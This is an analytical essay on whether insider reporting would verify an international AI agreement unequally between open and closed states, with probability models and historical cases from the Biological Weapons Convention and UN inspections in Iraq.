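# Insider reporting in AI agreements: the unequal exposure of democratic and authoritarian states

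## Why insider reporting might expose only one side

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit rival states to common rules on how they, and the companies on their territory, build and use the most powerful AI systems. The states that matter most are the United States and China, where most of these systems are developed. Neither trusts the other to keep its word, so they would need a way to check compliance. One way is insider-based verification, which relies on people who work in or near the regulated activity, such as employees who report a violation, scientists who answer an inspector's questions, or officials who talk to a foreign intelligence service.

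Critics object that insiders on one side would be more likely to report violations than insiders on the other. An American engineer who thinks her company is breaking a treaty can go to a journalist, a lawyer or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer in the same position has far fewer people to go to and takes a much greater risk by reporting. The United States is an open state, meaning that it has a free press, independent courts and a legislature that oversees the government. China is a closed state because it lacks these. The difference is one of degree, and open states also keep many secrets.

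### What an agreement might limit, and how rivals could check it

The rules could take many forms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists candidates such as regular tests of leading models for risks to international security, public disclosure of the computing that went into each model, a halt on any model whose risks nobody can manage, and restrictions on models for military purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter draft. It would regulate compute, meaning the specialised chips that large AI models need and the processing done on them. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a scale that several models had already passed in 2025, and require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations. Nobody could keep more than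 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The draft would also outlaw research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

A state that obeys such rules may gain little if its rival does not. Baker and colleagues point out that if only one state takes care that its AI systems neither help terrorists build weapons nor escape human control, it may face the same hazards from the other state's systems after weakening its own industry. States therefore want a way to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms for this from computer security. The Prover is the state whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks it. In an agreement between two rivals, each state is both.

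Much of the research concerns technical verification, which checks compliance with devices and computation. Security features in a chip could log what the chip has run. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and power sensors could show how heavily a data centre is being used. The Verifier could also re-run samples of the Prover's declared work and check whether the results match. Little of this is ready for use between rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for chip-based checks range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

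Insider reporting needs no new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible in less than a year. Whistleblowers decide to speak, whereas in interviews the inspectors choose the questions, and a witness may reveal a violation unintentionally because two accounts conflict. The third channel is human intelligence, in which a foreign service recruits or debriefs somebody with inside knowledge. This can work without the Prover's consent, which inspectors generally need to question a scientist. States also watch each other by national technical means (their own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing), which require neither insiders nor the other side's help.

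How much an agreement relies on insiders depends on what it forbids. A hidden data centre with thousands of chips draws power, gives off heat and appears in its suppliers' records. Research leaves much less evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. The paper catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects.

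### The argument, step by step

The critics' objection is easier to assess once its parts stand separately.

1. The agreement relies on insiders to reveal at least some serious violations.
2. An insider in an open state is far more likely to get word of a violation to the other side than an insider in a closed state.
3. So if both states cheat, the open state's violation will probably surface and the closed state's probably will not.
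4. So the agreement binds the open state only.

The reporting rate is the chance that one insider who knows of a violation gets word of it to the other side within a given time. An American insider can do this without contacting Beijing, because Chinese analysts can read what she tells a newspaper or a congressional committee. The detection gap is the difference between the chance that somebody discovers an open state's violation and the chance that somebody discovers a closed state's. Reporting rates can be very unequal without producing a wide detection gap, because detection also depends on the number of insiders.

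The philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of defectibility, which *Suspicious conspiracy theories* takes up, helps explain why the rates differ so much. A conspiracy is defectible if its members lose little and gain much by defecting. If a conspiracy is highly defectible and nobody ever defects, that is some reason to doubt that it exists. But if people who talk risk a long prison term or reprisals against their families, we should expect silence whether or not there is anything to hide.

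The final inference in the list needs more support than critics usually give it. A closed state that could cheat undetected might still comply, because its leaders might fear the same accidents or suspect that satellites and power sensors would catch them anyway. And discovery restrains an open state only if someone penalizes it afterwards. The premises therefore show only that the threat of discovery by insiders falls mainly on open states. This is a weaker conclusion than the one in the list, but the imbalance is still a serious problem for a government deciding whether to sign.

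### Three things that "exposure" can mean

Those who warn that insider-based verification would expose the United States may have different harms in mind. The obvious one is that the United States cheats and China finds out. The detection gap measures only this harm.

A second harm is collateral disclosure, in which checking compliance reveals legitimate secrets such as model designs or military uses. This can hurt a state that has broken no rule, because an engineer who explains to an inspector why a training run was lawful may have to explain how the run worked. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their draft risks leaking sensitive information, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security that is sharpest where a location or a count of chips could reveal strategic information. The imbalance here depends as much on who is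 ahead as on who has a free press. If American laboratories lead, an equal leak of designs from both sides still favours China. However, states have accepted a good deal of such disclosure in the past. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

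Exposure can also mean being bound by one's own courts and legislature. Once an agreement becomes domestic law in an open state, judges and political opponents can hold the government to it, whatever the rival knows. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) base part of their case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* on this difference in domestic enforcement. The difference would remain even if both sides could detect every violation, because a closed state's leaders would still not answer to their own courts.

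An open state can reduce this exposure when it drafts the agreement. Johnson and Leeds, who examined alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking their word, so they write agreements they expect to keep. Alliances among democracies are more likely to promise consultation instead of active fighting, and their defence pacts are more likely to specify when a member must help. The same caution in an AI agreement would mean looser limits for both sides.

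### From one insider to many

Suppose that n people know of a violation and that each has the same chance p of reporting it within a year. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the n people act independently of one another, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The reporting rates here are illustrative, not estimates for either country. If 300 people in an open state know of a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If 300 people in a closed state know of the same violation and each has a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 3%. About 30,000 people in the closed state would have to know of the violation for that chance to reach 95%.

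| People who know of the violation | Open state (p = 1%) | Closed state (p = 0.01%) | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% | 26 points |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 92 points |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 5 points |

Published contributor lists suggest that 300 people is a reasonable size for a frontier project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Scher and colleagues give shorter lists for Chinese models, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. All of these are far below 30,000. The lists omit the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who would know about a secret data centre, and they include people who might never learn that a training run had broken a rule. The numbers may also fall on both sides as AI systems take over the work. Scher expects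 that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it.

The 1% figure is harder to defend. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models leaks with the same expression and estimates p from three American secrets that came out. These were the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and the unsound forensic methods of the FBI laboratory. The estimates run from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. With 300 insiders, the highest estimate gives about a 7% chance of a leak each year, compared with 95% if p is 1%.

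Grimes meant these figures as lower bounds, and they are very low ones. The PRISM estimate assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's employees knew the secret. The FBI estimate assumes 500 people. If only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the scandal are counted, the same calculation gives about 0.4% per person per year. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 300 people would report within a year is about 73%. But all three secrets were exposed, which may push the estimates up, as Grimes admits. The open state's figure could therefore plausibly lie almost anywhere between 7% and 95%. All three cases are American, so they provide no evidence about the closed state's figure.

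Some violations need only a few people to know about them. Compartmentalisation, which divides secret work so that few people know enough to recognise a violation, protects secrecy more than a loyal workforce does. If 30 people know instead of 300, the open state's chance of discovery drops from 95% to 26% and the closed state's from 3% to 0.3%. The detection gap narrows to 26 points, but only because violations in the open state are also harder to detect. If the closed state limits knowledge to 30 people but 300 know in the open state, the gap is about 95 points. Grimes similarly suggests that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. For AI, the danger lies in research. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but that work on an alternative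 approach to machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

The chance that someone reports grows over time, but slowly. If the closed state's 300 insiders each have a 0.01% chance of reporting in any one year, the chance that at least one of them will report within ten years is about 26%. But a large AI project takes months, so a report in the tenth year would come long after the project ended.

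All these results assume that insiders act independently. Grimes states this assumption explicitly in the later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where leaks are independent events and the model has no memory. Real colleagues share employers, vetting, surveillance and often beliefs. Suppose a project is equally likely to have a workforce in which nobody would ever talk or one in which each person has a 2% chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 300 people falls to about 50%, because half the time nobody would talk.

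Shared loyalty of this kind can only lower the chance of discovery for a given average reporting rate, and it lowers the open state's chance far more. In the same exercise for the closed state, with an even chance that the rate is 0% or 0.02% per person, the chance of discovery stays at about 3%. The detection gap therefore falls from 92 percentage points to 47, though this does not mean the closed state is any easier to watch. Calculations that assume each person decides independently whether to report will overstate both the open state's visibility and the imbalance between the two states.

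### Openness as an advantage

A good reply to this argument is that the discovery of violations harms a state only if it commits them. If the United States intends to comply, its engineers' freedom to report violations is no burden, since they will have none to report. That freedom may even be an asset. Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), argues that democracies cannot easily bluff, deceive or launch surprise attacks, because outsiders can see into their politics. This weakens their bargaining position but makes their promises more credible. Lipson adds that constitutional rules and the political damage from abandoning public commitments hold their leaders to what they have signed. On this view, an open state is a more attractive partner partly because its own courts can bind it.

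Exposure to insider reporting could make an open state's compliance much more credible. Suppose China initially sees a 20% chance that the United States is cheating, and a year passes without a report from any American insider. If there was a 95% chance that a violation would have surfaced by then, China should lower its estimate to about 1%. A closed state cannot provide the same reassurance by making stronger promises.

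It is doubtful how far Lipson's claim applies to a pair such as the United States and China, because the claim concerns the durable settlements that democracies make with each other, where both sides are open. Even there, the evidence is disputed. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* accepts that democracies have longer-lasting alliances, but attributes this to democracies gaining the most credibility from a formal commitment, perhaps because others trust their word less without one.

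Openness can also mislead the state observing it. *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (Finel and Lord, 1999) examined seven international crises in which neither side wanted war and found that transparency often made matters worse, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, *Too Much Information*. Before the 1967 war, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had access to many Israeli press reports. They emphasised the most belligerent statements and the divisions in public opinion, and he could find support in them for whatever he already believed. A standing agreement would give both sides more time to work out what a report meant than they had in these crises, when decisions had to be made in days or weeks. Still, a Chinese official reading American newspapers for signs of cheating would find a similar mass of accusation and rumour.

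The reply assumes that insiders report only real violations, but the formula also applies to false reports. If 300 Americans work on a fully compliant project, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of making a mistaken or malicious allegation, the chance of at least one allegation in a year is 26%. In a closed state where each person's chance is a hundred times lower, it is 0.3%. An honest open state would therefore spend more time answering charges than an honest closed one. Baker and colleagues note that financial rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, a problem for the design of any whistleblower programme.

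Some reports would be hard to classify as true or false because the rules themselves would be open to dispute. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence, but permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. A technical body would interpret the boundary and could move it. Two engineers in the same laboratory could disagree in good faith about whether their project is allowed. In the United States, that disagreement might well reach the press and then Beijing, while a Chinese laboratory could settle it privately. Even if an American laboratory had followed the rules, a witness could disclose a model's design along with the evidence that it was lawful.

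The more serious problem is that a year without reports reassures China much more than it reassures the United States. If the United States starts with the same 20% suspicion as in the earlier calculation, but a Chinese violation would have had only a 3% chance of surfacing during the year, silence lowers that suspicion only to 19.5%. The United States has then learned next to nothing about China, while China has learned that the United States is almost certainly complying. At these rates, for the United States to gain as much from insiders as China does, about a hundred times as many people would have to know of a Chinese violation, or each of them would have to be about a hundred times as willing to talk.

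## The biological weapons ban: Soviet and American secrets under one treaty

Nobody has measured how often insiders report violations in a closed state, and few historical cases offer evidence. The best is probably the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bound the Soviet Union and the United States to the same prohibition but provided for no inspectors. Each side could learn about the other's secret work only from satellites, intercepted signals or people. The Soviet Union broke the ban on an enormous scale, and the United States ran secret projects that some of its own officials thought unlawful. Both secrets eventually came out, by different routes and after very different delays.

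Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and that Britain then proposed a treaty. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators chose to drop both provisions, which left the treaty without inspectors. States that joined promised not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but they could keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

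In *Governing dual-use technologies*, AI policy researchers Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat the convention as a warning against agreements that rely on self-reporting, because the Soviet Union cheated until defectors exposed it. That is true, but the defectors were themselves a form of verification, and it matters how long they took and how much they achieved.

### Biopreparat and its cover

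At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the ban, the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. More than half of the programme's staff eventually worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that posed as part of the drug and vaccine industry. The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes, and the ministries of agriculture and health ran others. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 facilities, plus an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

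Estimates of the Soviet programme's staff differ widely. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that the whole programme had more than 60,000 people, about 32,000 of them under his own authority. Another breakdown from Alibek, reported by Jonathan Tucker in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), totals about 70,000, including 40,000 at Biopreparat and 15,000 at the military institutes. Only some 9,000 of those at Biopreparat were scientists and engineers. Davis, a former British intelligence officer, puts Biopreparat alone at 50,000 or more in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999). Vladimir Pasechnik, the first insider to defect, gave 25,000.

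If 60,000 people worked on the Soviet programme and each had a 0.01% chance per year of reporting it (the illustrative rate for a closed state), about six reports would have reached the West every year. But no defector came from the programme until 1989. Either the Soviet rate was far below 0.01% or far fewer than 60,000 people understood what they were working on, and probably both were true.

The Soviet programme was extremely compartmentalised. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. Access required a special "F" clearance, and even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Biopreparat also used civilian work as cover. Davis estimates that this work never made up much more than 15% of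 the activity at any site, but the civilian label gave employees and visitors an innocent explanation for nearly everything they saw.

Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad, had read top-secret documents setting out the programme's aims, and knew that his staff were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics. Yet he told the journalist Mark Urban that he learned only after defecting that the work violated an international treaty (Urban, 1993, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*). If an institute director could be unaware of the ban, the people able to report a breach of it must have been a small fraction of the programme's staff.

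Those who did understand had reasons to keep quiet. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their history of the programme had attended briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Pasechnik recalled that many colleagues thought they had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to change anything.

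The briefings also suggest that an open state cannot reassure its rival through openness alone. American and foreign reporters watched the destruction of the American stockpile. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former weapons laboratories, then complained that the visit had been superficial. The FBI and the Army had made matters worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a covert American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about these messages only in early 1971. Leitenberg doubts that the messages changed Soviet policy. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to raw reports showing that the American programme was over, but did not necessarily pass them on. The evidence of American compliance therefore probably reached Moscow but stayed within agencies that had an interest in exaggerating the American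 threat.

### Sverdlovsk: an early report that settled nothing

In April 1979 maintenance workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter, and spores escaped over the districts downwind. At least 68 people died. The story got out fairly fast. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the first public report to October 1979, in a Frankfurt newspaper close to Soviet émigrés. American analysts had held satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring for months, but searched them for evidence only after this rumour appeared. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

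Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax was endemic to the region and veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. American intelligence rejected the explanation early, but others did not. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, much of which consisted of second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. He was sceptical. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, though some early reports had put the dead at a thousand or more. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated and probably added to Meselson's doubts. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

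Meselson changed his mind after Moscow finally let him in. On visits in 1992 and 1993, his team saw autopsy slides with signs of inhaled anthrax and found that nearly all the victims had been inside a narrow plume running southeast from the compound. He still disagreed with American analysts about the size of the leak. He estimated that it was a gram at most, which could have come from lawful defensive research, while they insisted that it was pounds.

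Multiplying the number of insiders by their reporting rate can overstate the chance of discovery, because a report may be hard to confirm. At Sverdlovsk the first report took six months, and general agreement about what had happened took about 15 years. In an open country, reporters would have been interviewing doctors the next day. In the Soviet Union no outsider could check the rumour, and the government had an alternative explanation that a distinguished scientist, arguing in good faith, found plausible. A closed state therefore benefits from its low reporting rate and also from its rival's difficulty in confirming the reports that do arrive.

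### What the defectors changed

Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989, during a business trip abroad. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, an officer who helped to debrief him, recalls that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues in Western intelligence already firmly believed in a substantial secret programme. They knew its outline but had little detail, especially about weapons, and had faced harsh criticism from academics. Western governments had also closed intelligence desks and let experts go after 1969 because they assumed the problem had gone away. The Federation of American Scientists describes the programme that Pasechnik revealed as ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

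One well-placed witness thus did what ten years of satellite images and rumour had not. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Soviet internal papers to reconstruct the less encouraging events that followed. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, which Hoffman takes as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to their own president. Leitenberg, however, argues that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew of the programme while he denied it to Western leaders. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as 15 Western approaches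 between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which got the programme closed.

Moscow did agree to visits. In January 1991 a small British and American team that included Davis spent two weeks at four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned everything and prepared civilian explanations. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors were shown a steel chamber where they believed staff had tested explosive germ weapons. The light was not working, and when a colleague passed Davis a torch, a man grabbed it in Davis's hand and would not let go. The inner door was covered in dents, which the hosts said workmen had made with a hammer because the door did not fit. The team left more suspicious than it had arrived, but without an admission. Alibek later confirmed that the programme was still running at the time and that officials had hidden the evidence as best they could.

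The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and in April he banned the work by decree. Alibek left for the United States the same year. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. Meanwhile, the British and American governments were losing confidence in the decree. Urban obtained a letter of August 1992 in which their foreign ministers complained that parts of the programme continued without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work on a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics.

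Further defections helped the two governments extract a new commitment from Russia, which agreed in the Trilateral Statement of September 1992 to open its Ministry of Defence's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then blocked this access from 1993 to 1996, and the talks ended. Western money for converting weapons laboratories to civilian research did bring access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

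The programme had a civilian and a military arm, and almost everything outsiders know about it came from people on the civilian side, some of whom had picked up military secrets from colleagues in relaxed moments. Zilinskas reported in 2016 that none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme had spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. The military institutes had about 15,000 employees, so a closed state that places forbidden work in its armed forces can apparently keep people quiet for decades, even after a political revolution.

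Pasechnik defected about two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, and Alibek defected after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Soviet state was stable for most of the programme's life under the treaty, and the programme had no known defectors in those years. It would be rash to expect as many defectors from present-day China as from a Soviet Union that was falling apart.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

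The New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published on 4 September 2001, described three American projects. The CIA began the first, Clear Vision, in 1997. After failing to obtain a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist, the agency decided to build a copy. Battelle, a military contractor, ran two sets of tests on how well the copy spread its contents. The copy had no fuse, and the testers used harmless substitutes for germs.

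In the second project, Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. They wanted to know how easily terrorists could do the same. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), they also wanted to know whether such a plant would give off detectable signs. They too used harmless substitutes. The third project, Jefferson, included a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and would not share, to test the American vaccine against it. Nobody had yet recreated the strain when the newspaper published its story.

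Few people in authority knew all this. White House staff learned of Clear Vision after it was under way. The Pentagon never told the White House about the Nevada factory, according to former officials, and President Bill Clinton, who took a keen interest in germ weapons, received no briefing on any of the projects. The CIA's spokesman replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees on its own work. According to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*, the United States also left the project out of its annual declarations to other members of the convention. Clear Vision stayed secret for about four years, until the newspaper story, and the CIA had ended it by then.

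The government's lawyers thought none of this work broke the treaty. They reasoned that the convention permits protective work, that the purpose was to understand a threat, and that an incomplete bomb without a fuse could not hurt anyone. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal".

The opposing argument is strongest against the bomblet. The allowance for protective purposes appears in the clause about germs, while a separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Defenders of Clear Vision could answer that the CIA had designed its copy for study, but the original design was Soviet and had certainly been meant for war. A State Department official argued that the ban covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building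 it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* accepts the two Pentagon projects as permissible defensive research, but reports that many experts thought the secret experiments violated the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter.

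The bomblet looks like a borderline breach, and the other two projects look lawful. Several officials conceded to the newspaper that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three at once. The American work was not on the level of the Soviet programme, which produced weapons by the ton. But it shows that when an open state's violations surface, they may be small and disputed, and the lawyers who defend them may be right.

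If the projects were lawful, the story was a case of collateral disclosure. Adversaries could learn from it what the CIA had failed to buy and what worried the Pentagon about its own vaccine. Fear of such exposure had already affected policy. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the Bush administration had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason, and that inspections would reveal American weaknesses to adversaries. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied any link between the rejection and the projects, but she too complained that the protocol would make defensive research very hard.

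RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research on the day the story appeared and called it purely defensive. The Times of London expected the news to deepen America's rifts with its allies, but Brugger found very little reaction a few weeks later. The European Union had not officially discussed the matter, though one European official worried that other states would find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story and must have helped draw attention away from it.

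### What the delays can and cannot measure

| | Soviet programme | American projects |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 60,000 to 70,000, few of whom knew of a breach | No published count |
| Years to disclosure | 17 from signature, or 14 from entry into force | About 4 from the start of Clear Vision |
| Channel | Defectors to foreign intelligence services | Officials talking to a newspaper |
| Consequence | Private protests, denials and staged visits, then an admission in 1992 | Same-day acknowledgement and little foreign reaction |

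Information did leak from the Soviet Union, but about 17 years after its diplomats had signed the treaty. Western governments kept Pasechnik's information to themselves, so the public waited even longer, and his first interview appeared only in January 1993. Such a delay is bad for a treaty on weapons that take decades to develop and stockpile, and it would make a leak useless for an agreement on AI, since a forbidden training run might last a few months.

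Four years would also be too long, which doesn't fit well with the critics' picture of an American engineer who telephones a journalist. Some of Clinton's aides worried about Clear Vision while it was going on, and a State Department official disputed its legality after the tests. But they objected through official channels, lawyers reviewed the matter, and nothing reached the press until the project was over. An employee of a commercial AI laboratory may well call a journalist. But an American government that wanted to break an AI agreement would be more likely to give the work to cleared staff at an intelligence agency or a military contractor, where the reporting rate is surely lower than the rate for the country as a whole.

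The delays give only rough estimates of disclosure rates. One defection from 60,000 people over the 14.6 years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's departure comes to about 1 in a million per person per year. Counting only Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers raises the figure to about 8 in a million. Both figures are somewhat low because the staff was smaller in the early years. The number of American insiders is a guess. If 200 people knew enough about Clear Vision to report it, one disclosure in four years implies a rate of about 1,250 in a million, and if 2,000 knew, 125 in a million. The American rate would then be between 16 and 1,100 times the Soviet one. That range includes a hundredfold difference between open and closed states, but it is too wide to favor that figure over many others.

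These figures are less reliable than they look, because each rests on a single waiting time. If the chance of a report is constant from year to year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from a fortieth of the estimate to nearly four times the estimate. The chance was plainly not constant in the Soviet Union, where the report came just as the state began to collapse.

Worse, nobody can include the violations that remain secret. Suppose that violations take 50 years on average to surface in a closed state and five in an open one. A historian looking at a set of violations that all began 20 years ago will know about 98% of the open state's cases but only 33% of the closed state's. The known cases will have taken an average of 4.6 years to surface in the open state and 9.3 in the closed one. Violations will therefore seem to take about twice as long to surface in the closed state,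 when they actually take ten times as long. Comparisons of famous scandals similarly tend to make closed states look leakier than they are, and the Soviet case may be famous largely because the Soviet Union fell. Another closed state could have run a similar programme and survived without the programme becoming known.

The same problem applies in a milder form to the United States, which might have run other projects like Clear Vision that no newspaper has found. It applies even to the Soviet programme. Because the military laboratories were closed to outsiders and their officers had stayed silent, Leitenberg could not say in 2014 whether or when the programme had ended.

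## Iraq: questioning scientists under a dictatorship

The Soviet defectors decided for themselves when to talk, because the biological weapons ban gave nobody the right to question Soviet scientists. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists and eventually backed it with the threat of war. Few closed states are likely to face stronger pressure to let their insiders speak.

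After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, oversaw the nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

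### Hussein Kamel and the documents

Insiders helped reveal Iraq's nuclear program early on. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence failures, recounts that in November 1990 American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had tried many ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad also seized papers on bomb design. One Iraqi document they had mentioned a "final experiment" with a nuclear device, which could have meant a test or an attack.

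Formal interviews were less useful because Iraq prepared the witnesses. UNSCOM (1998) reported that until August 1997 Iraq coached its staff to support a false account of how it had destroyed its missile launchers. The inspectors disproved the account with aerial photographs, which showed no activity at the sites at the alleged time.

Site visits could mislead too. According to a chronology by CBW Events, a 1994 inspection report concluded that the al-Hakam plant could not produce biological weapons because it lacked proper containment facilities. Iraq had in fact built it to mass-produce biological agents. Trade records began to expose the secret. Early in 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 they had imported far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's civilian laboratories could use. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied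 putting them into weapons.

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, describes him as the man responsible for developing and manufacturing Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq soon admitted much more, declaring 30,165 litres of biological agent, 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Before the 1991 war, American agencies had estimated that it might have made up to 1,000 litres. Iraq also gave the IAEA hundreds of thousands of pages on its nuclear programme, according to a United Nations report (1995).

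Kamel's flight seems to have mattered more than what he told inspectors. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* describes his three-hour debriefing in Amman on 22 August, by which time the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekéus, already knew most of the story of Iraq's biological weapons. When Kamel recalled that Iraq had filled "very few" missile warheads with germs, Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Ekéus also told him that Iraq had begun to change its policy when Kamel left. The Iraqi government could not know what Kamel was saying, so it had good reason to confess first. The Soviet government had responded to the first Soviet defector with denials, but it was not under sanctions and had no inspectors on its territory who could follow up what he said.

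Iraq gave a different account. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues* (1998), Al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, claimed that Kamel and a few others had kept the documents without the government's knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the coaching of witnesses, which continued for two more years.

Kamel also told Ekéus that the Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers, that officials had asked employees to take documents home, and that Iraq was keeping blueprints and moulds so that it could make missiles again. He said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and every missile. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that he had been largely right. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no substantial chemical stocks. But the inspectors had reason to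 be cautious in 1995, because Kamel denied that Iraq had ordered a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel, which Iraq's own government had admitted to the IAEA.

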